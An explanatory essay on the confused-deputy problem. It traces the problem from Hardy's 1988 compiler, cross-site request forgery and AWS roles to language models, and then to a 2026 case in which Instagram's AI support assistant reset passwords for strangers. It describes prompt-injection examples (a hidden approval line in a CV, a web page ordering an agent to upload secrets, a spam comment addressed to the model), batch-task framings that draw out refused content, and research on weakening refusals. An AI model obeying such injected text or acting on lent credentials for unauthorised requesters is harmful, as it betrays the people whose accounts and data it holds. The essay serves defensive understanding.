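# The confused-deputy problem in language models

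## Deputies, message roles and refusals: the background

The confused-deputy problem is a computer security fault in which a program uses its authority for a requester with less authority, because it cannot tell on whose behalf it is acting. The name goes back to a 1970s compiler. Language models now fail in ways that look very similar.

In a hypothetical case, someone in a chat window asks a model for an insulting message about the followers of some religion, and the model declines. Later the same model receives the same request as one row in a batch of several hundred, under instructions that describe the model as the part of a moderation system that supplies sample messages for testing a filter. This time it writes the message. The batch may have come from a real moderation team, in which case the model did useful work, or from the person in the chat window, but the model receives the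 same text either way.

### Deputies and principals

A deputy, in the everyday sense, is someone who acts for someone else and has the means to do so. A hotel receptionist is a deputy because the hotel has given her a key that opens every room. The hotel is her principal, meaning the party she acts for, and so, within limits, is each guest who asks her for something. Her authority is what she is able and permitted to do, and it is far larger than any guest's. If a stranger asks for the key to room 12 as though it were his room, and she hands it over, she has used the hotel's authority for someone who had none.

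*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) makes the same point with a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager but may be catastrophic from a stranger. Whether to carry out the request should depend on who sent it, and the wording does not reveal that.

David C applied the term "confused deputy" to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nothing in its workings separates the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read.

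### One stream of text, divided by role tags

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long string. The provider's software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model predicts the next token from all those before it. The string includes standing instructions from the operator (the business or developer that deploys the model), the user's question, any web pages that have been fetched, and the model's own earlier replies. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) observe that anyone who edits this string can change everything the model has to go on except its weights, the numbers set during training.

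The provider's software structures the string by inserting role tags, special markers that assign each stretch of text to a message role. Five roles are standard.

| Message role | Where the text comes from | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The operator, or the model's provider | As instructions that outrank the user's |
| User | The person using the product, or the operator's software | As requests to follow, within the limits that system text sets |
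| Reasoning | The model, working before it answers | As its own conclusions, ready to act on |
| Assistant | The model's replies | As its own output, to continue from |
| Tool | Programs that the model calls, such as a web browser | As information to use, never as orders |

The last column describes what is intended, but experiments in a later section show that models often go by how a text sounds instead of by its tag.

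The column also mixes two kinds of trust, authority to give orders and reliance, and a forger can exploit either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks sources by authority: fixed rules that nobody can override, then OpenAI's own system messages, then the developer's messages, then the user's, then default guidelines. Assistant and tool messages, quoted passages and attached files have no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates some to them. (OpenAI keeps the word "system" for its own messages and calls the operator's "developer" messages.) Reasoning text has no authority to override other sources, but a model relies on it without rechecking it, since reasoning would otherwise be pointless.

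OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters other than the ranking, such as conversations with teenagers. Models also do not reliably follow the ranking. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec a target and gives reasons why its models fall short of it, including that no training process can cover every situation.

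Message roles developed to meet practical needs and were not planned as a security measure. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, people got answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, by typing a label for each speaker and leaving the space after the last label blank. The model had seen plenty of dialogue in that format, so it filled in the reply. In 2022, ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with tags that users could not write or change. Tags for tools and reasoning followed as new needs arose.

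Users of a hosted model cannot write a real tag. If someone types one into the chat window, the provider's software breaks it up into ordinary characters. In the first edition of its Spec, OpenAI (2024) stated that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. A tag is therefore a reliable record of which channel a text came through, but a much less reliable record of who wrote it. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI describes the user role as being for input from end users or as a catch-all for data. Developers may also send "assistant" messages that no model wrote.

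### Refusal as learned behaviour

A model refuses when it declines to give content or take an action that its training or instructions rule out. Training produces something like a tendency to continue certain kinds of text with certain kinds of words, rather than a lock on the forbidden content.

Developers commonly instil the tendency to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. In the set that *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, harmful requests are paired with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, all written beforehand by the model being trained. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) points out that whoever picks the examples has to choose categories of harm, kinds of intention and ways of phrasing a request. The model then has to extend the pattern to requests that nobody thought of.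 The same paper suggests, as a hypothesis not yet established, that some failures come from a general readiness to go along with the user, and not only from gaps in the examples.

Refusal training can also overshoot and, unlike a lock, reduce a model's general ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. When the safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability. In the reverse order, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability intact.

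Refusal may be a very simple learned pattern. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Half of one model's answers to the harmful instructions began with the same few words, whereas the most common opening among answers to harmless instructions appeared about 1% of the time. In a second experiment, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal, and separately with one fixed sentence unrelated to the request. It learned each within roughly 100 training steps, and the learning curves give no sign that it learned the refusal differently from the unrelated sentence.

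Further training weakens such patterns. Zhang and colleagues designed a refusal that explains what is harmful about the particular request, and it held up better than the alternatives. Even so, Mistral-7B, a small model, gave harmful answers to about 11% of a standard set of harmful requests after the safety training and to 70% after further fine-tuning. They note that even harmless further training can weaken refusal. Since harmless training does not teach a model harmful content, the model must have had that content, or the means of composing it, all along.

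These are small models, and refusal may be harder to suppress in large ones. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that an internal edit that suppresses refusal in small models is not enough to suppress it in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Refusal also depends on how a request presents its purpose and setting, and to some extent it should. OpenAI wants its models to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although a thief could use the second answer too. The company concedes that this is not ideal, and treats the remaining risk as misuse by people, to be handled through its usage policies. Stated purpose can matter even for arithmetic. The model should give the volume of a spherical bomb of a certain radius to someone who merely asks, but withhold it from someone who says he is buying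 the explosives. A model has to take stated purposes into account to be much use to the shopkeeper, but users can easily make one up, so a model that accepts every stated purpose can be talked into nearly anything.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does. The candidate has no direct access to the system, but the recruiter's software gives his CV to the model.

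In a jailbreak, a user makes a request on their own behalf, worded so that the model gives content it would normally refuse. The model may correctly identify who is asking.

OpenAI treats prompt injections and jailbreaks as separate risks. In a prompt injection, a third party misleads the model, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. In a jailbreak, the model does harm by doing what the user or developer says. The terms are worth keeping apart because the remedies are opposite. The model should stick more closely to what its principal wants when it faces an injection, but refuse what the user or developer wants when it faces a jailbreak.

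Some attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A user may try to get past a refusal by writing a message that imitates a system prompt or the model's own earlier replies. Ye and colleagues count such messages as prompt injections because the user is claiming the authority of a higher role. They add that jailbreaking is the broader practice. A user who puts a request inside a plausible story, without imitating another role, is attempting a jailbreak but not a prompt injection.

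### Lent credentials and withheld content

Neither term specifies what the attacker gains. A model can misuse credentials that someone has lent it for files, accounts or tools, or it can misuse its own ability to produce content that its developers have trained it to withhold.

Two experiments by Ye and colleagues show the difference, using the same technique in both. In one, they put 313 harmful requests to chat models and counted an attack as successful if the model answered. In the other, they set up an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, and gave it a command line and a local file of secrets. They asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload the file, and counted an attack as successful if the agent sent the file to a remote server. The successful attacks on the agent gave away something that belonged to its user, while those on the chat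 models produced text that the models could compose for anyone.

The hotel desk example closely matches the case of lent credentials, which have a rightful holder who can decide how much access to lend. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the tools would allow, and then to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software that doesn't involve a language model. For example, a confused model cannot forward emails from an account it cannot access.

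Operators cannot limit withheld content in this way, because they did not lend it and cannot remove it from the model, which brings it to every deployment. Filters around the model can catch some of its output, but inside the model the learned refusal is the only guard. It is also less clear whose authority the asker is borrowing. A moderation team may have a good claim to sample insults that a stranger lacks, but OpenAI allows no one a working recipe for a nerve agent, whatever the context. The cases in later sections therefore fall into two groups, and a fix for one may not help with the other. The support assistant that changed account details for strangers misused lent credentials, while the work assignments that drew out harmful text concern withheld content.

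### Models as parts of a service

Much legitimate work reaches a language model as an unpleasant task with no person attached, so a model that closed the gap in the opening example by refusing all such tasks would also refuse legitimate work. Companies often use language models as service components, which are parts of a larger software system that take inputs from other parts and return outputs. OpenAI notes that for some developers an application consumes the model's output, usually in a precise format, and that a model behind such an application cannot know whether a separate end user exists.

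The simplest case is a moderation classifier, which reads a user's message, alone or with a model's reply, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that returns a category of harm and a risk score from 0 to 100, so that each platform can set its own cut-off. It suggests 20 for a strict platform and 60 for a loose one. Platforms' rules do differ. X permits consensual adult content if it is properly labelled, while some Reddit communities restrict it.

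Models that companies trained for the purpose do much of this work, but general chat models do it too. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a moderator by giving it written criteria for each level of strictness. They also had a language model draft the labels for their test set, which people then checked and corrected. This raised each annotator's output from about 25 items an hour to about 90. All of these jobs require a model to read threats, slurs and requests for criminal help, and to answer in the expected format. A model that responded to slurs with an apology instead of a label would leave the platform without the protection the label was meant to provide.

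OpenAI therefore allows its models to translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even where they would refuse to write it. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has the material gains little from having it processed. The models may not add harmful material of their own or fill in missing parts, and the exception covers information but not actions.

Under that rule, a model should label the insults in a moderation queue but decline to write new ones for the batch in the opening example. The rule is harder to apply than to state, because both jobs can arrive as terse instructions with a required format and a long list of nasty inputs. A classifier can also become a confused deputy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a spam filter reads a comment that assures any language model that the comment is not spam. If the model then returns "not spam", the spammer has used the site owner's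 authority to approve the comment. A model seldom has anything outside the text to check a claim against. As OpenAI acknowledges, it rarely knows the user's intent, how its output will be used or which other safeguards exist. Most of its evidence about whether a job is genuine therefore comes from whoever writes the job's description.

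## Hardy's compiler, and the same fault in browsers and cloud services

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how, around 1977, a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates the code people write into a form that a machine can run. Hardy calls his story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. The compiler and the operating system, the software that controls access to files, both worked as designed, but together they let a customer overwrite a file that he had no right to touch.

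### How the compiler overwrote the billing file

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which language features its customers used, so its engineers made the compiler record this in a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, and wrote that file's name into the compiler.

A program on this system ran with the permissions of the customer who started it, and an ordinary customer could not write to files in SYSX. To let the compiler update its statistics, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory, SYSX. That directory also contained the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. The accident then happened in four steps.

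1. A customer who had come to know the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. Because of the licence, it could.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

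Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, and the mechanism is the same either way. The check in step 3 correctly established that the compiler could write to the billing file, but it should have tested whether the customer could.

### The fixes that Hardy rejects

Having the compiler check the file name before using it would not have solved the problem. Rejecting every name in another directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting only names in SYSX could have blocked someone with legitimate access to that directory, and the programmers wrote that part of the compiler before anyone had thought of the name "SYSX". Rejecting only (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and the engineers would have had to change the compiler every time they added one. A list of forbidden names also takes no account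 of who is asking, so it will either block people who have access or let through people who don't.

Hardy insists that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the engineers added the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To foresee the trouble, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it would not have been clear what to do.

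Changing the operating system's rules also caused problems. Each new clause that let programs open some class of files created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy traces all this to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence. The engineers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. The licence was what security engineers now call ambient authority, permission that applies to everything a program does without the program having to specify it for each action.

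Tymshare then added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities. When the compiler was using the customer's authority, an attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. This solved the compiler's problem, but some of Tymshare's other applications soon needed more than two authorities. The system also had permissions for things other than files, each with a separate mechanism. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes spread through the whole system.

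### The same request with access lists and with capabilities

Most operating systems, then and now, protect files with access lists. Each file has a list of who may read or write it, and the system checks the list when a program requests the file by name. Hardy's alternative was capabilities, a term unrelated here to a language model's abilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. A program without a capability for a file cannot refer to it.

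Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Suppose Tymshare had replaced the blanket licence with a separate list for each file, and put the compiler on the list for (SYSX)STAT but not the list for (SYSX)BILL. The billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the file for debugging output. The operating system would have found the compiler on that file's list and let it overwrite the statistics. Finer lists reduce the damage, but they cannot protect the files that the deputy must write to.

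In later versions of the story, the compiler is usually responsible for the billing file, so it has a legitimate reason to write there. The table shows how a request proceeds in that simpler version.

| Step | With access lists | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator installs the compiler | The administrator adds the compiler to the billing file's list | The administrator gives the compiler a capability for the billing file |
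| The customer chooses a file for debugging output | The customer types the billing file's name. Nothing checks this, since anyone can type a name | The customer has to hand over a capability for the file. He has none for the billing file, so the attack stops here |
| The compiler writes debugging output | The system checks whether the compiler may write to the named file. It may, and it overwrites the billing records | The compiler uses the capability that the customer handed over, which can only lead to a file the customer could already write to |
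| The compiler records the charge | The system makes the same check as before, whether the compiler may write to the file | The compiler uses the capability that the administrator gave it |

With access lists, the system makes the same check for debugging output as for billing, so it cannot distinguish the two. Capabilities give the compiler a separate reference for each job, supplied by the party it does that job for.

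*The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's paper, explains how ordinary Unix systems can do something similar. When a Unix program opens a file, it gets a file descriptor, a numbered handle that also determines whether the program may read or write. Programs can pass these handles to each other but cannot obtain one by guessing its number. In the slides, a small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the handle to the compiler, which always writes debugging output to, say, handle 3. The system still checks permissions when the launcher opens the file, but it checks the launcher's permissions rather than the compiler's.

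Hardy had a commercial interest in capability systems. When he wrote the paper, he was senior architect at Key Logic, and he recommends KeyKOS, the company's capability-based operating system. He gives no measurements for his claims that capability systems were smaller than equivalent systems with access lists and performed excellently, but readers can check his analysis of the compiler without them.

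### A definition with four conditions

Hardy never defines a confused deputy formally. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a preprint about how authority should pass from one program to the next, offers a definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) meet four conditions:

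1. The user lacks the privilege: (o, r) is not in Priv(U).
2. The deputy has it: (o, r) is in Priv(D).
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, the deputy performs o on r.

In Hardy's story, o is writing and r is the billing file, and all four conditions hold. They also hold for normal use of the compiler at Tymshare, where nothing goes wrong. An ordinary customer could not write to (SYSX)STAT, but the compiler could. When the customer asked for a program to be compiled, the compiler wrote to (SYSX)STAT as a result.

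Gallo deals with this later in the preprint by adding two requirements. The request must pick out the target, and the requester must not have been entitled to cause the action. The first requirement excludes the compiler's statistics, which always go to the same file, whatever the customer types. The second excludes a payment service that moves money between banks for a shopper, because she is entitled to cause that payment even though she has no access to the banks' systems. The overwritten billing file meets both requirements, because the customer chose it and had no right to have it changed.

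The revised definition is much better but harder to apply. A system can look up a permission to write, but someone has to decide what each requester is entitled to make each deputy do. Gallo also leaves open how a system would distinguish an action caused by a request from one the deputy started for its own purposes. An attacker who could disguise the first kind of action as the second would escape the rule.

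The term can also be applied too broadly. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes in its entry on the confused deputy, *CWE-441*, that one could find the pattern in most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. For example, if a bug lets a stranger run code through a program, the program already had permission to run code, and the stranger only got it to run the wrong code. If every such case counts, the term explains very little. A later section considers whether the definition fits language models.

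### Whether capabilities are enough

Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a file, although many engineers regard them as two ways of recording the same facts. Both can be read from a table of permissions with a row for each program and a column for each file. An access list is a column, and a program's capabilities are a row. But the table doesn't show how a program refers to a file. With access lists, the name and the permission are separate, so they can come from different parties. In the compiler story, the customer supplied the name and Tymshare supplied the permission. A capability both identifies the file and grants permission to use it, so nobody can direct a deputy to a file without already having access to it.

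They call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that it makes the common type of confused deputy impossible. They distinguish it from a weaker property, the absence of ambient authority, which only requires a program to select a permission for each action. That helps if the program keeps track of what each permission is for, but a deputy that tries every permission it holds until one works is as easy to confuse as before. They also concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

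The claim about the common type is easy to mistake for a claim about all confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, found that others had taken it that way, and that nobody had defined the problem precisely enough to prove anything. They designed a very small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, every piece of code runs with a fixed level of authority, and an attacker may insert any code he likes at one point in the program. Their definition starts from some given contents of memory and considers each location r that the attacker would like to change. The program is free of confused deputies if, whatever code the attacker inserts, at least one of two things is true of the value that ends up in r:

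- The attacker had no control over it. Any other code in the same place would have led to the same value.
- The attacker did not need a deputy. Some code running on his authority alone could have put the same value in r.

Hardy's compiler fails this test under access lists but passes it under capabilities, because the attacker cannot give the compiler a reference to a location he isn't allowed to write to.

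Rajani and colleagues then construct attacks that capabilities don't prevent. In the simplest, a privileged program copies a value from a location that anyone can write to into a protected location r. If the attacker writes 42 into the open location, 42 ends up in r, and if he writes 41, r gets 41. He therefore controls what goes into r, even though he can't write to it directly. He never names r or handles a reference to it. The program uses its own reference to r, as its author intended. Rajani and colleagues liken this to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and the server passes them on to the database.

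In a variation without copying, the privileged program reads a true-or-false value that the attacker controls and writes 41 to r if the value is true and 42 if it is false. Again the attacker decides what r contains. Rajani and colleagues call attacks like these implicit designation. Capabilities stop only explicit designation, as in Hardy's story, where the customer supplied the target.

They do prove that capabilities can prevent every attack, but only under restrictions that they say make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Neither the memory nor the privileged code may initially contain a reference to any location that the attacker wants but cannot write to, yet a deputy is useful because it has such references. The only exemption is for code that the programmer has marked as "endorsed". The part of the compiler that works out the charge needs this exemption, because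 a customer may properly influence his own bill, for example by submitting a longer program.

A better method is to label every value with the least trusted source that contributed to it, and refuse to write a value with a low label into a protected location. Rajani and colleagues prove that this provenance tracking prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, without restrictions on the code or the memory, as long as the labels also account for the conditions that decided which instructions ran. Tracking only copied values stops the attack with 42 but misses the variation with the true-or-false value. Full tracking takes more computing time and halts some harmless programs, such as one that copies a less trusted value into a more trusted location when no attacker is involved. It also doesn't restrict endorsed code, so it gives no protection where a programmer has endorsed the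 wrong code.

The attack with 42 would not count as a confused deputy under Gallo's revised definition, because the request does not specify the target. That restriction is reasonable, since without it the term would also cover SQL injection and much else. But the result matters under any definition. A capability determines which file a requester can reach through a deputy, but not whether the deputy should rely on the contents of what the requester sends. Some recent designs for language-model agents therefore combine capabilities with provenance tracking, as a later section describes.

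### Browsers and forged requests

Hardy's problem recurred on the web on a much larger scale. A browser acts for its user, but it also displays pages from any site the user visits, and those pages can make the browser send requests to other sites. When a user logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the user. W3C, the web's main standards body, writes that cookies have traditionally followed the ambient authority model, in which the browser attaches them to all requests to the site that set them.

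This makes possible an attack called cross-site request forgery. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, an article written as background research for a protection in the Go programming language, gives an example. The attacker's page contains a form addressed to the "send money" page of another site, with hidden fields that specify the recipient and an amount of 1,000,000. The victim's browser submits the form with the victim's cookies attached, so the request looks as though the site's customer had made it. The attacker could not have moved the money himself, but his page made the victim's browser do it, without his ever learning the contents of the cookies.

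*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes a flaw of this kind in Gmail in late 2007. A malicious page could make a visitor's browser send Gmail a command, which Gmail treated as the visitor's own. The paper reports that an attacker used the flaw to add a filter to David Airey's account. The filter forwarded Airey's mail to the attacker, who was then able to take over his web domain. A footnote adds that Airey later repudiated the incident, so the theft is less certain than the flaw.

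The usual defence in 2008 was a secret token. The site puts a long random number into each of its forms and accepts a request only if it includes the right number. A page on another site cannot normally read the number, so it cannot forge a valid request. But developers have to add the token to every form, and Barth and colleagues found that developers often overlooked the login form, because before login there is no session to tie a token to. An attacker could exploit this by logging the victim in to the attacker's account. In one attack, a victim who thinks she is adding a credit card to her PayPal account adds it to a dishonest merchant's account instead.

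The alternative is to check where a request came from. Browsers already sent a header, a line of information attached to a request, with the address of the page that caused it. Barth and colleagues placed advertisements that made 283,945 browsers contact their servers, and recorded how often this header was missing. It was often missing on unencrypted connections, which they attributed to privacy concerns, since a full address can reveal what someone was reading. A site that required the header on encrypted connections, where it was rarely missing, would have worked for 99.9% of the users they observed. They proposed a new header that would identify the site but not the page.

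Browsers adopted that header, called Origin, and later added Sec-Fetch-Site, which shows whether a request came from the same site or a different one. All major browsers have sent Sec-Fetch-Site since 2023, and *Cross-Site Request Forgery* now recommends it as the main defence because developers do not have to change their forms. The site can reject any cross-site request that would change something. This works because the browser sets the header and a page cannot alter it.

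A more thorough fix would be to stop browsers from attaching cookies to requests from other sites. A site can already ask for that when it sets a cookie. Browser makers tried to make it the default, but the attempt mostly failed. It broke many of the services that let people log in to one site with an account at another, because those services rely on the same behaviour that the attackers exploit.

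### Cloud services that act for many customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage. Its documentation page *The confused deputy problem* illustrates the fault with a fictional contractor, Example Corp, that monitors its customers' AWS accounts and helps them cut costs. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that someone else can take on temporarily, in its own account. The customer configures the role so that Example Corp can take it on, and sends Example Corp the role's identifier, which AWS does not treat as a secret.

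The attacker needs only that identifier. A second customer of Example Corp learns or guesses the first customer's identifier and submits it as its own. When the second customer asks for a report on its account, Example Corp takes on the first customer's role and collects the first customer's data. AWS checks whether Example Corp has permission to use the role, which it does. The identifier plays the same part here as the file name did at Tymshare.

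AWS's remedy is an extra value called an external ID. Example Corp assigns a different one to each customer, such as 12345 for the first and 67890 for the second. The first customer adds a condition to its role so that AWS lets Example Corp assume the role only if the request includes 12345. Whenever Example Corp acts for a customer, it includes that customer's external ID in the request. If the second customer submits the identifier of the first customer's role, Example Corp sends it to AWS with 67890, and AWS refuses the request.

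The external ID does not have to be secret. Anyone with permission to view the role can see it, and the second customer gains nothing by learning the number 12345, because Example Corp looks up which number to send in its own records. AWS stresses in its guide to third-party access that the contractor must generate the IDs, since a customer who could choose one might choose someone else's. Somewhat inconsistently, AWS also advises customers in the guide to use a value known only to them and the contractor. An unguessable value does no harm, but the protection comes from having the contractor assign the ID.

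The protection also depends on the customer, because the condition is optional. If the first customer never adds it, AWS ignores the external ID and the attack works as before. AWS therefore asks contractors to test every role they receive by trying to take it on with and without the right ID. If the attempt without the ID succeeds, the contractor should not store the role's identifier until the customer has corrected the settings.

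The deputy can also be one of AWS's own services. CloudTrail, which logs activity in an AWS account, can write its logs to a storage area in a different account if the owner of that storage area adds a rule allowing it. But the rule applies no matter whose account CloudTrail is logging, so a stranger who knows the storage area's name can set up logging in his own account and send the logs there.

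For these cases, AWS attaches to its services' requests the account, organisation and resource that the service is acting for. The owner can then add a source condition to the rule so that CloudTrail may write only when acting for, say, account 111122223333. The stranger cannot change the account number that AWS attaches, however he configures CloudTrail.

### What the repairs have in common

In every case so far, the deputy or the system behind it made a decision without reliable information about who had asked, and the repair supplied that information in a form the requester could not forge. At Tymshare, a capability would have shown that the customer had access to the file. A browser's header shows which site a request came from, and an external ID shows which customer a contractor is working for. The requester may see this information or even cause it to be sent, but another party vouches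 for it.

*ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, attributes cross-site request forgery to the loss of this information between one message and the next. Because of that loss, the paper argues, access lists cannot produce correct decisions once more than two parties are involved. The system can identify who made a direct request, but when a deputy passes the request on, it can identify only the deputy.

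MITRE likewise defines the fault as a program passing on a request without sufficiently preserving the request's original source. One of its examples takes place within a single chip. A processor running untrusted code tries to read protected data, and the chip blocks it. The code then instructs another component, which copies data from place to place, to fetch the same data. That component makes the request under its own identity, which has access, so the read succeeds. In the repaired design, the copying component passes on the identity of the code that started the request, and the chip blocks the request.

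Gallo gives a proof that some such information is unavoidable. A system cannot have all three of the following: deputies with their own authority, protection against confused deputies, and permission checks that ignore which request led to an action. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result matters in practice. Services such as a compiler with a statistics file need their own authority, and few operators would knowingly accept confused deputies, so the checks have to take the request into account.

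The attack with 42 showed that content can go unchecked even when its source is reliably known. The same is true in browsers. Barth and colleagues point out that a site needs separate protection against attackers who insert a script into its own pages. When such a script sends a request, the browser correctly reports that it came from the site, and the site carries it out.

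## A support assistant that changed account details for strangers

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for help with accounts they did not own. Meta, which owns Instagram, had given the assistant the ability to restore access for people locked out of their accounts. The assistant let the strangers choose new passwords because no working check confirmed that the email address they gave belonged to the account they named.

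### How the takeovers worked

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making account recovery faster and simpler. It reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a global rollout of the assistant, which would help with passwords and profile settings at any hour. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, advertises that the assistant can take actions itself, such as resetting a password, whereas older help centres only pointed people to articles.

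Hackers later released a video of their method. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), a hacker made his connection appear to come from near the account holder's home, asked for a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. He told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him reset the password.

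Meta gave its own explanation on 5 June, in letters to the attorneys general of several US states. The letter to Nebraska, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), calls the tool High Touch Support. People who are locked out of their accounts can ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. The system should have compared that address with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", it sent the link to whatever address the requester gave.

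These descriptions do not quite match. In the video, the assistant adds a new address to the account and sends a code. Meta describes a link sent to an address that had never belonged to the account, and does not mention changing the address on file. In both versions, the stranger gains control of the password.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The breach may have started earlier, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. By the end of May, hackers had defaced the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and the account of a senior US Space Force official.

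Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse, removed the faulty code and cancelled all the reset links it had produced. It then required affected users to authenticate again and told them to reset their passwords. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report, quotes internal documents in which Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and keep all its other products running.

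### What remains disputed or undisclosed

Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people. The first report on the filing, Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), describes this as "at least" 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta regards the figure as an upper bound, because some of the people who logged in may have been the accounts' owners. Meta's letter to Nebraska supports the upper-bound reading, since it treats its count of 37 affected users there the same way.

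The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw give a larger total of roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Hackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The hackers may have reset the passwords of the other 14,000 accounts but failed to log in, although Isaac and Tan do not explain the difference.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would explain such a gap. Meta and the hackers who released the video both said it kept the hackers out. But Engadget cites security researchers who said the method worked even on accounts with this protection. If they were right, Meta's count is too low, because it includes only accounts without two-factor authentication.

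It is also unclear when the attacks stopped. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of later attacks. Meta says it does not know what personal information the intruders saw. The company also does not specify in its letter what instructions the model had, whether it could see the address on file, or whether human support staff relied on the same faulty code.

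### The parallel with the billing file

The incident follows the pattern of Hardy's compiler closely.

| | Tymshare's compiler | Instagram's support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A customer who could not write to the billing file | A stranger who could not log in to the account |
| What the requester supplied | The name of the billing file | The account's username and an email address |
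| What authority the deputy used | A licence to write to any file in its directory | The power to start a password reset for other people's accounts |
| What the system checked | Whether the compiler could write to the file | In the hackers' video, whether the requester could read mail at the address he had just given |
| What it should have checked | Whether the customer could write to the file | Whether the address belonged to the account |

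The case also meets Gallo's revised definition, since the stranger chose the target and had no right to have its password reset. Stone told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not at fault. That may well be true, but the incident is still an example of a confused deputy, because Hardy's compiler also worked as designed.

The one-time code made the procedure look like a security check. In *The Deputy Did What It Was Told*, a commentary on the incident, astral100 (2026) points out that the check was circular, because the assistant sent the code to the stranger, who gave it back. This proved only that he controlled his own mailbox.

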